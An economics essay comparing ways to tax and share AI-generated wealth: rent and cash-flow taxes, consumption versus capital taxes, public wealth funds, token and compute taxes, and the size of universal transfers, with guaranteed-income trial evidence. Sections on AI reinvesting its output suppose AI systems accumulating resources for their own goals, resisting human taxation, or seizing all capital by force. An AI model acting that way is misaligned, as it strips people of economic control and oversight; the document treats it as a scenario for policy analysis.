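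The choice of tax base may depend heavily on how large AI companies' rents turn out to be. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes, for illustration, that the owner of an AI model charges a markup worth 25% of the value added by AI. Without this markup, competition drives the simulated net return on AI to zero, and robot and corporate taxes collect very little of AI's value. The simulation also assumes that the owner can book the profit in another country regardless of where the servers are, so the simulated government uses a 10% levy on AI revenue and a 30% tax on licence fees that leave the country.

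A levy on revenue is an imprecise way to tax rents. If a company sells $100 worth of AI services that cost $75 to provide, including a normal return on its capital, a 10% levy takes 40% of its rent. A rival with the same revenue but costs of $95 also pays $10, which leaves it $5 short of covering its costs.

A cash-flow tax targets rents more precisely. Suppose the government refunds half of every dollar a firm invests and takes half of every dollar the investment returns. A firm that invests $100 risks only $50 of its own money. If the project returns $105, the firm keeps $52.50, a 5% return, the same as without the tax. If the project returns $150, the firm still earns 50% on its own money, and the government gets $75 for the $50 it put in. Every project that was worth doing before the tax is still worth doing. The profit tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model is harmless for a similar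 reason.

The method requires the government to share losses as well as gains, and this matters most in research. Suppose ten laboratories each spend $100 million on a new kind of model. Nine fail, and the tenth earns $1,050 million. Together they earn a normal return of 5% on the $1,000 million they spent, although the winner's return looks like an enormous rent on its own. A 50% tax on the winner's profit, with no refund to the losers, would leave the ten with $575 million, and nobody who expected such a tax would start a laboratory. Governments rarely pay refunds on that scale. A high tax on the winning model once it exists would also discourage the next round of research, even though it seems harmless because the research behind that model is already paid for. So a government must again be able to promise that it will not take too much.

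A government could also mistake the return on an investment for a rent. Mining companies can find more rare earths by exploring, and a unique dataset may have cost a great deal to collect.

Corporate income taxes already work partly as rent taxes, because firms can deduct depreciation and interest, which together come close to exempting the normal return. In the United States, these deductions can be generous enough to subsidise investments paid for with debt.

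If a government cannot separate rents from normal returns, it has to tax both at the same rate, and that rate should be higher than it would be without rents. For example, if normal returns have an elasticity of 0.5, rents do not respond to tax, and rents make up 30% of capital income, the overall elasticity is 0.35 and the maximin rate rises from 67% to 74%.

### The case for taxing or sharing capital

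Growiec and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Korinek and Lockwood. They expect almost all income to go to the owners of compute and robots, so they argue that lasting equality requires either broad ownership of that hardware or a universal transfer, funded by capital taxes, that rises in line with capital income. They think a consumption tax would help, but less.

People who save a lot pay little consumption tax in any one year. If people save a share s of their income, a consumption tax at rate t divides the real value of that income by s + (1 − s)(1 + t). A 100% tax halves the real value of a year's income for someone who spends everything, but cuts it by only a sixth for an owner who saves 80%. A 50% tax on capital income would halve the owner's income however much she saved.

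The two camps differ on how to treat income that owners save. Korinek and Lockwood judge policies by what people consume over their lifetimes. In their view, a consumption tax still reaches saved income when someone spends it. Growiec and colleagues measure inequality in yearly income and in ownership, so for them saved income adds to inequality. They also assume that taxes do not slow the growth of capital. Under that assumption, a capital income tax would have no efficiency cost, and Korinek and Lockwood would have no reason to avoid it.

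In a simple example, an owner has $1 million in AI capital that earns 10% a year, and she spends a fifth of her income after any capital income tax. The government either taxes her capital income at 50% or adds a 500% consumption tax to prices, and pays out the revenue each year to people who own nothing. Discounted at 10%, each tax takes $833,000 of her $1 million, so the present value of her lifetime consumption is the same under both.

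| | Transfers in the first year | After 30 years | After 60 years | Her capital after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% tax on capital income | $50,000 | $162,000 | $526,000 | $10.5 million |
| 500% tax on consumption | $16,700 | $168,000 | $1.7 million | $101 million |

At first, the capital income tax funds transfers to poor people three times as large as those from the consumption tax. But the consumption tax lets the owner's capital grow at 8% a year instead of 4%, so it funds larger transfers after about 30 years.

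If only the people who receive the transfers count, a utilitarian who values consumption c as log c would choose the consumption tax when discounting future wellbeing by less than about 3.4% a year. A prioritarian who values it as −1/c would choose the capital income tax at any positive discount rate, because current recipients are much poorer than future ones. A maximin planner would choose the capital income tax for the same reason.

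In theory the government could avoid this choice by borrowing. It could adopt the consumption tax, pay out the larger early transfers in the first row, and borrow the difference from the owner. She would keep the full return on her savings and the poor would lose nothing, as in Korinek and Lockwood's result. But after 30 years the government would owe her $5.7 million, more than half of her total wealth, and the debt would keep growing. A government that deep in debt to its richest citizen would be strongly tempted to default, and she would know that. So the consumption tax's advantage depends on even more trust than the one-time levy does.

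Wealth may also matter for reasons that consumption does not capture. An owner with $101 million can pay for political campaigns against the tax, even if she lives modestly. If people value wealth for itself, as Saez and Stantcheva assume, a consumption tax reduces real wealth only temporarily. Someone who wants enough savings to buy $1 million of goods will accumulate $2 million if the tax doubles prices. Saez and Stantcheva point to Russia, where large differences in wealth re-emerged after communism ended. Weinzierl adds that taxes on capital help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and thinks this benefit could far outweigh the lost investment. Legitimacy is not part of any of the three criteria, but the breakdown of a system that people rejected would be a harm under all of them.

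Some owners, or AI systems that accumulated capital for themselves, might reinvest nearly everything forever. A consumption tax would collect almost nothing from them.

### Public wealth funds and universal basic capital

A government can also own capital instead of taxing it. A public wealth fund holds shares for the public and can pay out the returns. Under universal basic capital, each person receives rights to a share of capital income. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal that would require large firms to transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these rights, or ownership would soon concentrate again. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a related proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for generative AI firms to pay taxes in equity, which would make the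 public a part-owner.

The economic effect depends on how the government gets the shares.

- If it buys them at market price, nobody loses, but the poor gain only to the extent that the shares earn more than the money cost.
- If it takes them from existing owners once, the fund is a levy on wealth, with the same need for a believable promise not to repeat it.
- If every new company must hand over a fifth of its shares for nothing, investors pay the full cost and receive 80% of the return, as they would under a 20% tax on all proceeds.
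- If the government pays a fifth of the cost and receives a fifth of the return, the arrangement is a cash-flow tax under another name.

Korinek and Lockwood favour public shareholding mainly as insurance. If AI progress stalls, the fund earns little, but wages and wage tax revenue hold up. If AI replaces most workers, wage tax revenue shrinks just as the fund's shares become valuable. A government would have to buy the shares before their price fully reflects such a boom. Korinek and Lockwood also mention windfall clauses, voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits.

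Growiec and colleagues say that universal basic capital keeps up with the economy automatically, whereas politicians can let a cash transfer fall behind, but this is true only if the public's share of capital stays constant. Suppose a fund starts with 40% of all capital and pays out everything it earns, while private owners reinvest enough for their capital to grow by 8% a year. After 30 years the fund owns 6%. To keep its 40%, it must either reinvest as much as the private owners do, which means smaller payments now, or claim part of every new investment, which discourages investment. Public ownership therefore involves the same choice between present and future transfers as a tax. It has an advantage over a tax if it is harder to evade, since the fund receives dividends as a shareholder without first having to find the owners' income.

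### Where compute, token and robot taxes fit

Many proposals for taxing AI specify what to tax but not which economic activity would bear the tax. Korinek and Lockwood sort them by whether the tax falls on final consumers or on production.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax on consumers' use of AI | Consumption | Little harm to investment, but pushes people towards untaxed goods |
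| Tax on robot services, such as home cleaning | Consumption | The same |
| Token tax on firms' use of AI | An input to production | Firms avoid AI even where it is cheaper |
| Tax on compute or robots | Capital | Owners build less of both |
| Auctioned permits to build compute or robots | Capital, paid in advance | Similar, but harder to evade |
| Cash-flow tax on AI companies | Rents | Little harm if the government shares losses |

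Language models process text in small units called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. A token tax on someone chatting with an AI at home is a tax on consumption. If it also applied to a parts supplier, a car maker and a dealer who each used AI, the car's price would include the tax three times. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business use, as a value-added tax in effect does.

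Growiec and colleagues rate the token tax lowest of the policies they review because they expect AI software's share of total income to shrink to almost nothing. They have in mind a tax on the software's earnings. A tax on the price consumers pay for tokens would also fall on the chips and electricity used to produce them, so it could still raise money after software became cheap. But it would cover only one kind of spending, and a general consumption tax would raise more with less distortion.

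The two camps do disagree about taxing compute and robots. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and would use one only if something limited the consumption tax. (Korinek is an unpaid member of the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company, which had no input into the analysis.) Growiec and colleagues regard the same hardware as the only tax base that will last. They treat a plan to auction permits for building robots and compute, and pay the proceeds to citizens, as equivalent to a capital tax that funds a universal transfer. Companies would find the permits harder to evade than a tax on profits, because they would have to pay before they built anything.

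Korinek and Lockwood object to compute taxes as a way to raise revenue in an economy that can already tax consumption. Their objection does not rule out taxing AI to support the pay of people who still have jobs, which Growiec and colleagues recommend once office workers start to consider manual work. For a country that hosts data centres for the rest of the world, both taxes have drawbacks. It may have few consumers of its own, so a consumption tax would collect little from the machines on its territory, but a high compute tax would give their owners a reason to build the next ones elsewhere.

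## What if AI systems reinvest most of what they produce?

A consumption tax reaches only what people spend on themselves. Suppose machines produce $100 million a year in a community of 1,000 people, and one person owns them all. She already has everything she wants, so she spends $1 million a year and reinvests the other $99 million. The government adds a 900% tax to the price of consumer goods and divides the revenue equally among everyone. If she still spends $1 million of her own money, each of the others can consume about $900 a year. If she spends enough to keep consuming as much as before, each of them can consume about $8,900, which is still far less than the $100,000 per person that the machines produce.

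If an AI system owned the machines and bought only more machines, a consumption tax would collect nothing. Today consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), so most output reaches people. Korinek and Lockwood describe a later stage in which AI systems both produce most of the value and absorb a growing share of it. This could happen if ownership ends up with a few people who can hardly consume more, or if AI systems accumulate resources because resources help with almost any goal. Growiec and colleagues add that competitive pressure might lead companies to let AI control its own earnings, or that AI might take control by force. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, sets this stage aside because it occurs only in the most extreme forecasts.

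### A tree that people can harvest

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, an AI entity owns all the capital, and a tax on that capital is the only source of human consumption. Each year has three steps, shown here with $500,000 of capital per person:

- The capital grows to $625,000, and the entity spends $25,000 of this on its own goals. People neither tax this spending nor benefit from it.
- The government takes a fixed share of the remaining $600,000, and people consume all of it. At a rate of 4%, each person gets $24,000.
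- The entity reinvests the other $576,000, so next year's capital and next year's tax revenue are both 15.2% larger.

The tax falls on the whole stock of capital, not only on the year's growth. Korinek and Lockwood compare this capital to a growing tree, where harvesting more now leaves less to harvest later.

If people's wellbeing is the log of consumption, the best rate is

t = 1 − δ

where δ is the human discount factor, the weight on next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. With δ = 0.96, the rate is 4%. Raising it to 5% would give people 25% more to consume at first, but capital would grow more slowly. After about 21 years they would consume less than under the 4% tax, and the gap would keep widening.

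The formula balances these two effects. A small increase dt in the rate raises consumption by a proportion dt/t for a given stock. It also shrinks the stock by a proportion dt/(1 − t) every year, and these losses add up. With δ = 0.96, the average year in the discounted sum is 24 years away, so the total loss is 24·dt/(1 − t). The gain and the loss are equal when t is 1/25.

With log utility, how fast the capital grows does not affect this rate. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer, so an extra dollar benefits them less, and the two effects cancel.

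### Three planners and many generations

The cancellation depends on how quickly the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 1/c^η to someone consuming c, and the stock would grow by a factor R each year without the tax. In the example R is 1.2. Korinek and Lockwood's general formula then becomes

t = 1 − (δR)^(1/η) / R

The one worked example uses η = 2 and gives about 11%. It uses η to describe how willing people are to shift consumption between years, rather than to compare ethical criteria. But the formula also works for comparing ethical criteria. The utilitarian with utility log c has η = 1, the prioritarian who maximises the sum of −1/c has η = 2, and the maximin planner is the limit as η grows without bound.

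This extension requires one change to the model, which has a single representative person who lives for ever. With only one life, a prioritarian has nobody to give priority to. The three planners disagree only if the people alive in different years are different people. These are the results if they are:

| Planner | Best tax on the stock | Share of the year's growth taken | Consumption in the first year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
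|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4% | 24% | $24,000 | $99,000 | $1.7 million |
| Prioritarian | 11% | 63% | $63,000 | $129,000 | $529,000 |
| Maximin | 17% | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The maximin planner takes all the growth and holds the stock constant. If consumption rises over time, the first generation is the worst off, so the planner raises that generation's consumption until it equals that of every later one. If the planner took more, the stock would shrink and the last generation would be the worst off. Rawls did not apply maximin between generations. He proposed a separate principle of just saving, under which each generation puts something aside for the next.

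When one person owned all the machines, the three planners chose almost the same tax on capital income, but that case involved only people alive at the same time. Here they disagree widely because growth creates inequality between generations. If capital grew by 50% a year, they would choose rates of 4%, 20% and 33%. At about 4.2% growth, which just offsets the discounting, all three would choose 4%. At 2% growth the order reverses, to 4%, 3% and 2%, because the utilitarian would run down the stock and leave later generations poorer than the first.

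### Should future wellbeing count for less?

The 4% comes from the discount factor. Korinek and Lockwood call it a common estimate of the human discount rate, but whether a planner should use the rate at which people discount their own futures is debatable. Their planner solves a version of the saving problem that the mathematician Frank Ramsey posed in 1928. *Should we discount future generations’ welfare?* recounts that Ramsey regarded discounting future generations' wellbeing as "ethically indefensible", although economists and philosophers have defended the practice since the 1960s.

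In an earlier after-dinner talk to a private society, Ramsey had spoken as if he did discount the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours an explanation by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, who suggested that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the 1928 paper a public one. On that distinction, 4% is a personal rate used for a public purpose.

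Experts who advise on public discounting mostly choose lower figures. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed them on the rate for future wellbeing. The most common answer was zero, the median 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, in the passage that Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes. (The same experts' median rate for discounting future money was 2%. It is higher partly because it allows for future people being richer, which the harvesting formula handles separately.)

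At the median discount rate of 0.5%, the utilitarian planner sets a tax of 0.5%, and each person gets $3,000 in the first year. With no discounting, the planner has no best tax rate. A lower positive rate eventually gives people more than a higher one and stays ahead forever, so the planner always prefers to cut the rate further, but at a rate of zero nobody ever consumes anything.

Tjalling Koopmans argued more generally that no satisfactory ranking of endless sequences of generations treats them all equally. Hammond and Stern (2018) report that Kenneth Arrow accepted the argument, perhaps reluctantly. A utilitarian can partly avoid this problem by counting the chance that future people will never exist. If humanity had a 1% chance of dying out each year, the best tax would be about 1%, even for a planner who valued every life equally. That tax would still leave people in the first generation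 with only $6,000 each, so that people 30 years later could have about $1 million.

The other two planners are much less sensitive to discounting. The prioritarian's rate falls only from 11% to 9% when the discount rate goes from 4% to zero, because −1/c stays below zero however rich people become, which limits how much future wealth can make up for present poverty. The maximin rate stays at 17%, since δ drops out of the formula in the limit. A utilitarian who finds the first generation's sacrifice unacceptable must therefore either discount future wellbeing or accept that wellbeing rises more slowly with consumption than log c implies.

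### How the AI entity responds, and whether it matters morally

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the entity reinvests the same share of its resources whatever the tax rate, because its utility is also logarithmic in its own spending. A tax would normally change how much an owner saves, but here a higher tax slows capital growth only because the government takes more of the capital.

Straub and Werning's planner also taxes capital owners whose wellbeing has no weight, and the whole pattern of taxes depends on how the owners' saving responds. That response matters here too. If the entity's elasticity of substitution between spending in different years is s instead of 1, the best constant tax for the log utilitarian is (1 − δ)/s. An entity with s = 2 responds to a tax by spending more on its own goals and reinvesting less, so the best rate falls to 2%. An entity with s = 0.5 reinvests more to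 make up for what it loses, so the best rate rises to 8%. Nobody has measured this elasticity for an AI system, although developers might be able to influence it in training.

The model also gives no weight to the entity's wellbeing. This is easy to defend if the entity represents a few billionaires who already have all they want, but harder if it represents AI systems with interests of their own. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes a case for giving some AI systems direct moral consideration. If wellbeing consists in having one's goals or desires fulfilled, as some theories hold, outcomes could be good or bad for such a system even if it felt nothing. The paper also takes seriously the opposing view that only beings capable of feeling have wellbeing. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave reasons on both sides, including the argument that all wellbeing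 consists in, or depends on, experience.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reduces the question to λ, the weight placed on resources that AI agents use up for ends people did not intend. If λ is 0, these resources are pure waste, which the paper calls the parasite view. If λ is 1, they are the legitimate consumption of humanity's successors, and even the disappearance of human consumption is acceptable if the AI civilisation does well enough.

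In the harvesting model, such a weight changes the rate to

t = 1 / (1 + 24(1 + λ))

for a utilitarian with δ = 0.96. With λ = 1, the tax halves to about 2%, because slower growth now harms two parties and only one of them receives the revenue. If the entity counted as much as nine people for every human, the rate would be 0.4%. A maximin planner would first have to decide whether the AI or the people were worse off, and it is not clear how anyone could compare them.

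The rates also stay low because of the assumption that the government must pay out everything it collects. If it could invest, a planner who gave the AI no weight would take all the capital in the first year and run it for people's benefit. The $25,000 that the AI spends on its own goals would then also be available to them. The utilitarian would still pay out 4% a year, but consumption would grow by 20% a year instead of 15.2%, reaching about $5.9 million after 30 years instead of $1.7 million.

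Korinek and Lockwood reach the same conclusion for a non-profit that runs AI for humanity. It should spend nothing on separate AI goals and should pay out a fraction 1 − δ of its resources each year. Someone would still have to choose the non-profit's welfare function. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that any function built into such an AI is bound to differ from what some people want, and may differ from the average preference. One of its example functions counts the number of people as well as how well off each is. With that function, population growth of 1% a year would lower the tax in the harvesting model with log utility from 4% to 3%, because more people will be alive to benefit later.

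### Could people still collect the tax?

According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, the tax lawyer Xavier Oberson concludes that making AI systems themselves taxpayers is unworkable, and that tax bills must go to identifiable people or companies. That works as long as every AI system has an owner. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on corporate income tax, which governments already collect from legal entities that are not human. Governments would have to remove the deductions that now exempt the normal return, because a harvesting tax is meant to take part of it.

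Weinzierl sees little difficulty if people remain in charge of the AI, because output would be so abundant that discouraging some investment would hardly matter, and most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits. If people are not in charge, he asks why the AI would let them tax it, and suspects that "taxation will not really be meaningful". The harvesting model assumes that the government can collect its share every year for ever from an entity that owns everything.

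Growiec and colleagues describe a middle case, in which AI systems own capital but respect human property. People and AI then run parallel economies, and the human share of total output shrinks towards zero because the AI economy grows faster. For a country's inhabitants, they note, gains that go to autonomous AI are no different from gains that go to foreigners. Inequality among people might even fall as their share shrinks, so a government that tracked only inequality would miss the loss.

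The risk of losing the power to tax is a reason to set a higher rate now. Suppose there is a 5% chance of losing it each year, and what people have afterwards does not depend on earlier tax rates. The utilitarian then multiplies next year's weight of 0.96 by 0.95, which gives 0.912, and the best tax rate rises from 4% to 8.8%. If the risk grew with the AI's share of the economy, the best rate would be higher still, because letting that share grow would make losing the power to tax more likely.

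People could also save part of the revenue as capital to live on if the tax stopped. Korinek and Lockwood think that public or widely spread shareholdings might slow the shift to an economy that bypasses people. But shares are useful only while AI systems honour them. In Growiec and colleagues' last scenario, the two economies compete for energy, land and minerals, and the AI seizes all the capital, whoever owns it, and decides how much income people get, which could be none.

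## How large should a universal transfer be, and should it require work?

As long as people can still collect taxes, the size of a universal transfer follows from the government's budget:

transfer per person = tax rate × average taxable amount per person − other public spending per person

The government in Korinek and Lockwood's model spends only on the transfer, and can add the returns on any capital it owns. Real governments also pay for schools, hospitals and armies, which leaves less for transfers. In the earlier example of ten people, one of whom owns all the machines, public services costing $20,000 per person would cut the maximin transfer from $38,500 to $18,500. The maximin planner cannot offset any of this cut, because its tax already raises the maximum revenue. The utilitarian planner, whose tax starts slightly lower, would raise it from 61% to 64% and pay out $18,400.

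### What $1,000 a month costs

The United States had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *U.S. Population Growth Slows in 2025* (2026), which uses Census Bureau estimates. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses International Monetary Fund forecasts, puts American GDP this year at $32.64 trillion, so the payments would equal 12.6% of GDP.

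American taxes now raise about 25% of GDP, so total taxes would have to rise by half to pay for the transfer. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax would raise 25% of GDP, assuming consumption is two thirds of GDP. By the same arithmetic, the transfer alone would need a 19% consumption tax, and the transfer plus everything the government does now would need 56%. They put personal income at roughly 80% of GDP, so a tax on it would have to rise by 16 percentage points to pay for the transfer.

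A 19% consumption tax also raises prices, so $1,000 would buy only about what $840 buys today. To buy as much as $1,000 does today, the payment would have to rise to about $1,230 a month and the tax to 23%.

These figures overstate how much money moves between people. With a 19% tax, someone who consumes the average amount, $63,700 a year, pays as much extra tax as they receive from the transfer. Someone who consumes $30,000 pays $5,700 and gains $6,300. But everyone still faces the 19% tax on their next purchase, and the waste from people avoiding the tax depends on that rate. The cost would be lower if the transfer replaced some existing benefits, although people who now get more than $12,000 a year in benefits could end up poorer.

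Growth makes the same payment much cheaper. The table assumes that population and prices stay the same and that consumption remains two thirds of GDP:

| GDP per resident | Cost of $1,000 a month | Consumption tax needed | Monthly payment at 12.6% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95,500 (today) | 12.6% of GDP | 19% | $1,000 |
| $191,000 (doubled) | 6.3% | 9% | $2,000 |
| $955,000 (ten times) | 1.3% | 2% | $10,000 |

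If machine owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to a third of GDP while GDP doubled, the tax would have to stay at 19%.

Growth could pay for the transfer without higher tax rates. If GDP doubled, taxes still took 25% of it, and other public spending did not grow, the government would have an extra $23,900 a year per resident, or nearly $2,000 a month. The last two conditions may not hold, because wage tax revenue shrinks relative to GDP as the labour share falls, and people in a richer country usually want better schools and hospitals. In Bastani and colleagues' model of European budgets, automation increases deficits if public services grow with demand.

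### A fixed living standard or a fixed share of output

A government could set a universal transfer at what $1,000 a month buys today or at 12.6% of GDP. Both would cost the same at first. If GDP kept growing at the 4.3% annual rate that the Bureau of Economic Analysis reports for the third quarter of 2026, it would double in about 16 years, and the transfer set as a share of GDP would then be worth twice as much as the other.

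A payment fixed in dollars would do worse than either. With prices rising by 2.1% a year, it would lose 29% of its purchasing power over those 16 years. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggest tying it to total output, total income or the capital stock. They expect owners of capital to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than capital income does.

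The choice of index matters most while the labour share is falling. Suppose capital income is 40% of output today, and the government sets the transfer at 31.4% of capital income, or $1,000 a month. If output doubles and capital's share rises to 95%, the transfer becomes $4,750 a month, compared with $2,000 for a transfer tied to output. Indexing the transfer to capital income therefore raises payments fastest when workers are losing their wages, and raises them little if AI progress stalls.

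Tying a universal transfer to the capital stock does not raise the money to fund it. Suppose there is $1 million of capital per person, it earns 10% a year, and a 50% tax on that income raises $50,000 per person. If the government pays everyone a yearly transfer equal to 2% of capital per person, it hands back $20,000 each, leaving $30,000 per person for all other public spending. The population as a whole then pays a net tax of 30% on capital income. Growiec and colleagues likewise note that a transfer tied to capital lowers the effective rate of capital tax.

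Utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin planners would all set a universal transfer at a constant share of output, as long as inequality and elasticities did not change. This does not settle how much inequality is acceptable. If one person consumes $10,000 and another $100,000, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer person under a utilitarian criterion with log c, and a hundred times as much under a prioritarian one (β = 1). If both people's consumption doubles, these ratios stay the same, so each planner faces the same trade-off and chooses the same tax rate. A maximin planner chooses the rate that raises the most revenue, which depends on the elasticity and not on how rich the country is. If ownership became more concentrated, the utilitarian and the prioritarian would raise the share.

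A payment that guarantees a fixed living standard fits the view that the government has done its duty once everyone has enough, rather than utilitarianism. A utilitarian who accounts for basic needs would move slightly towards such a payment. If the first $10,000 of consumption only keeps a person alive, so that wellbeing is log(c − 10) with c in thousands of dollars, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone consuming $20,000 as to someone consuming $110,000. If both amounts double, the ratio falls to seven. The best payment would therefore be a somewhat smaller share of output as the country grew richer, but it would still rise.

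Holding the share constant might also be a mistake during the transition. Atolia and colleagues calculate what workers would vote for as automation spreads through the American economy. Workers choose lower taxes on capital and smaller transfers at first, because owners then build machines faster, which raises wages and transfers later. Compared with leaving taxes unchanged, this raises welfare by the equivalent of only 0.7% of consumption for workers and 21.6% for owners. All the workers in the model can work and live to see the gains. Someone who lived on the transfer alone and died before it recovered would lose, so a maximin planner would probably reject the plan.

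### What people do when they receive cash

The largest American trial of a guaranteed income paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived around Dallas and Chicago. Their average household income was about $29,900, so the payments raised it by 40%.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the payments reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less. Recipients' annual income, excluding the transfer, was about $1,800 lower than the control group's. For each dollar of transfer, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. These figures come from the January 2026 revision. The first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The employment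 effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), estimated an income loss of $1,500 a year and a 2.0-point fall in participation.

Most smaller programmes had less effect on work. Vivalt and colleagues compare theirs with four others:

| Programme | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | Participation down 4.1 points |
| Compton Pledge, California | $450 a month on average for two years | Moderate fall in income besides the transfer |
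| Baby's First Years, four cities | $333 a month for six years, to new mothers | None found on mothers' employment |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | $400 a month from November 2020 to August 2021 | None found |
| One-off payments during the pandemic | $500 or $2,000 | Slightly lower earnings, same employment |

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, counts 122 American pilots since 2017. Across the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments increased employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But in the four trials that paid at least 500 people, they reduced employment by an average of 3.2 points. The four large trials deserve more weight, because most of the others were small and many of their participants dropped out. All the trials took place during or close to the COVID-19 pandemic,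 and none was permanent or nationwide.

Alaska has the nearest thing to a permanent universal transfer. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and found no effect on total employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that residents spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs that offset any reduction in willingness to work. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, about an eighth of the yearly payment in the trial.

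Lottery prizes can be much larger. In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues estimated that winners earn 4 to 17 cents less over the rest of their lives for each dollar won, with young winners reducing their earnings most. Among American winners, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found that earnings fell by about 50 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income in a year. Vivalt and colleagues caution that lottery players may be richer and more willing to take risks than the people a guaranteed income would target.

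The cleaner's wellbeing formula also implies a response of 50 cents. With no wage tax, his reservation wage is the annual transfer divided by 4,000 hours, so $1,000 a month would stop people like him from working only if they could earn less than $3 an hour. At $4,000 a month the threshold is $12 an hour, and a 30% wage tax raises it to about $17. If the trial's smaller response is closer to the truth, people would stop working only at larger transfers.

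None of these studies reproduces a nationwide transfer funded by taxes. If people with average incomes pay as much in tax as they receive, the transfer makes them no richer, and only the higher tax rate discourages them from working. The trial's participants paid nothing towards their $1,000. Their position resembles that of workers who receive a transfer funded by the owners of machines, which is the relevant case after automation. They also knew the payments would end after three years, which gave them a reason to keep a good job.

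### Which of these effects would still be a cost?

When a household chooses to give up 28 cents of earnings for each dollar it receives, the cost to society is only the lost tax, which is about 8 cents if the tax rate is 30%. Golosov and colleagues estimate a loss of 10 cents of tax per dollar for lottery winners. Vivalt and colleagues therefore conclude that recipients gain nearly a dollar for each dollar the trial's transfers would cost a government, including lost tax revenue.

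That loss shrinks as wages fall. If a cleaner earning $20 an hour works 100 fewer hours, a 30% tax collects $600 less. If competition from robots has cut his wage to $2, it collects only $60 less. Several of the trial's disappointing results would also matter less. The payments lengthened the average spell without work by 0.8 months, from 7.8 months in the control group, and did not lead people to better jobs or help more of them gain degrees. Advocates had hoped for better results partly because better jobs bring in more tax, and that gain would be much smaller in an economy with few jobs.

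What people do with their time would matter more. The trial's participants spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. A parent who spends an extra hour with a child produces something valuable whether or not robots do all the paid work. So evidence that people use free time mainly to relax is mildly disappointing for any transfer, although they benefit from leisure too.

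### Why economists often prefer to subsidise low pay

Diamond and Saez's case for paying low earners more than people without jobs comes from a result that Emmanuel Saez published in 2002. Suppose people decide only whether to take a job that pays w a year. Let P be the amount by which the government's finances improve when someone takes it, counting both the tax they pay and any benefits they lose. Let η be the percentage by which the number of such workers rises when their gain from working, w − P, rises by one per cent. If the government pays each of them a dollar more:

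- It spends a dollar per worker, which is worth g to society, where g is the worker's welfare weight.
- The number of workers rises by a proportion η/(w − P), and each new worker brings in P.

At the best policy these effects cancel, which gives

P / (w − P) = (1 − g) / η

If g is above 1, P is negative, so the government should pay people extra for taking the job. For example, if the job pays $15,000, η is 0.5 and g is 1.1, the best policy gives the worker $3,750 more than someone without a job. If g is 0.8, the worker's net transfer should instead be $4,290 lower than that of someone without a job. A maximin planner who considers people without jobs the worst off gives the worker a weight of zero, so P is $10,000. Work subsidies therefore appeal to a utilitarian who thinks low-paid workers are needier than the average person, but not to a planner who cares only about the worst-off person,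 unless that person has a job.

The formula leaves out changes in hours worked, and including them weakens the case for subsidies. A large subsidy for low earners must shrink as pay rises, which discourages people who earn slightly more from working more.

For given values of g and η, the best subsidy is a fixed fraction of the wage, so it shrinks toward zero as low wages do. In the example the fraction is a quarter, so if the job pays $2,000 a year instead of $15,000, the subsidy falls from $3,750 to $500. Low-paid workers may also stop being needier than average. In the example of ten people and one owner, each person without machines has a utilitarian weight of 1.09. If one of them took a job that raised their consumption by 10%, their weight would fall to 0.99, and the best policy would be a very small tax. An equal payment to everyone is then close to the best the government can do with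 cash.

During the transition, a modest subsidy on top of a universal transfer can favour low-paid work while it still pays enough to matter.

### Should people have to work for it?

A government could also make the transfer conditional on work. Today this might do recipients little harm. With $12,000 a year of transfers and a wage of $20 an hour, the cleaner would choose to work 1,700 hours, so a 1,000-hour requirement would not affect him.

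Suppose his wage falls to $2 an hour and the transfer rises to $40,000, so he would rather not work. Under his wellbeing formula, he would need an extra $13,300 a year to make up for losing 1,000 hours of free time, but the job pays only $2,000. The rule therefore costs him the equivalent of $11,300 a year. It makes sense only if his work is worth at least that much to other people, or to him in ways he does not notice.

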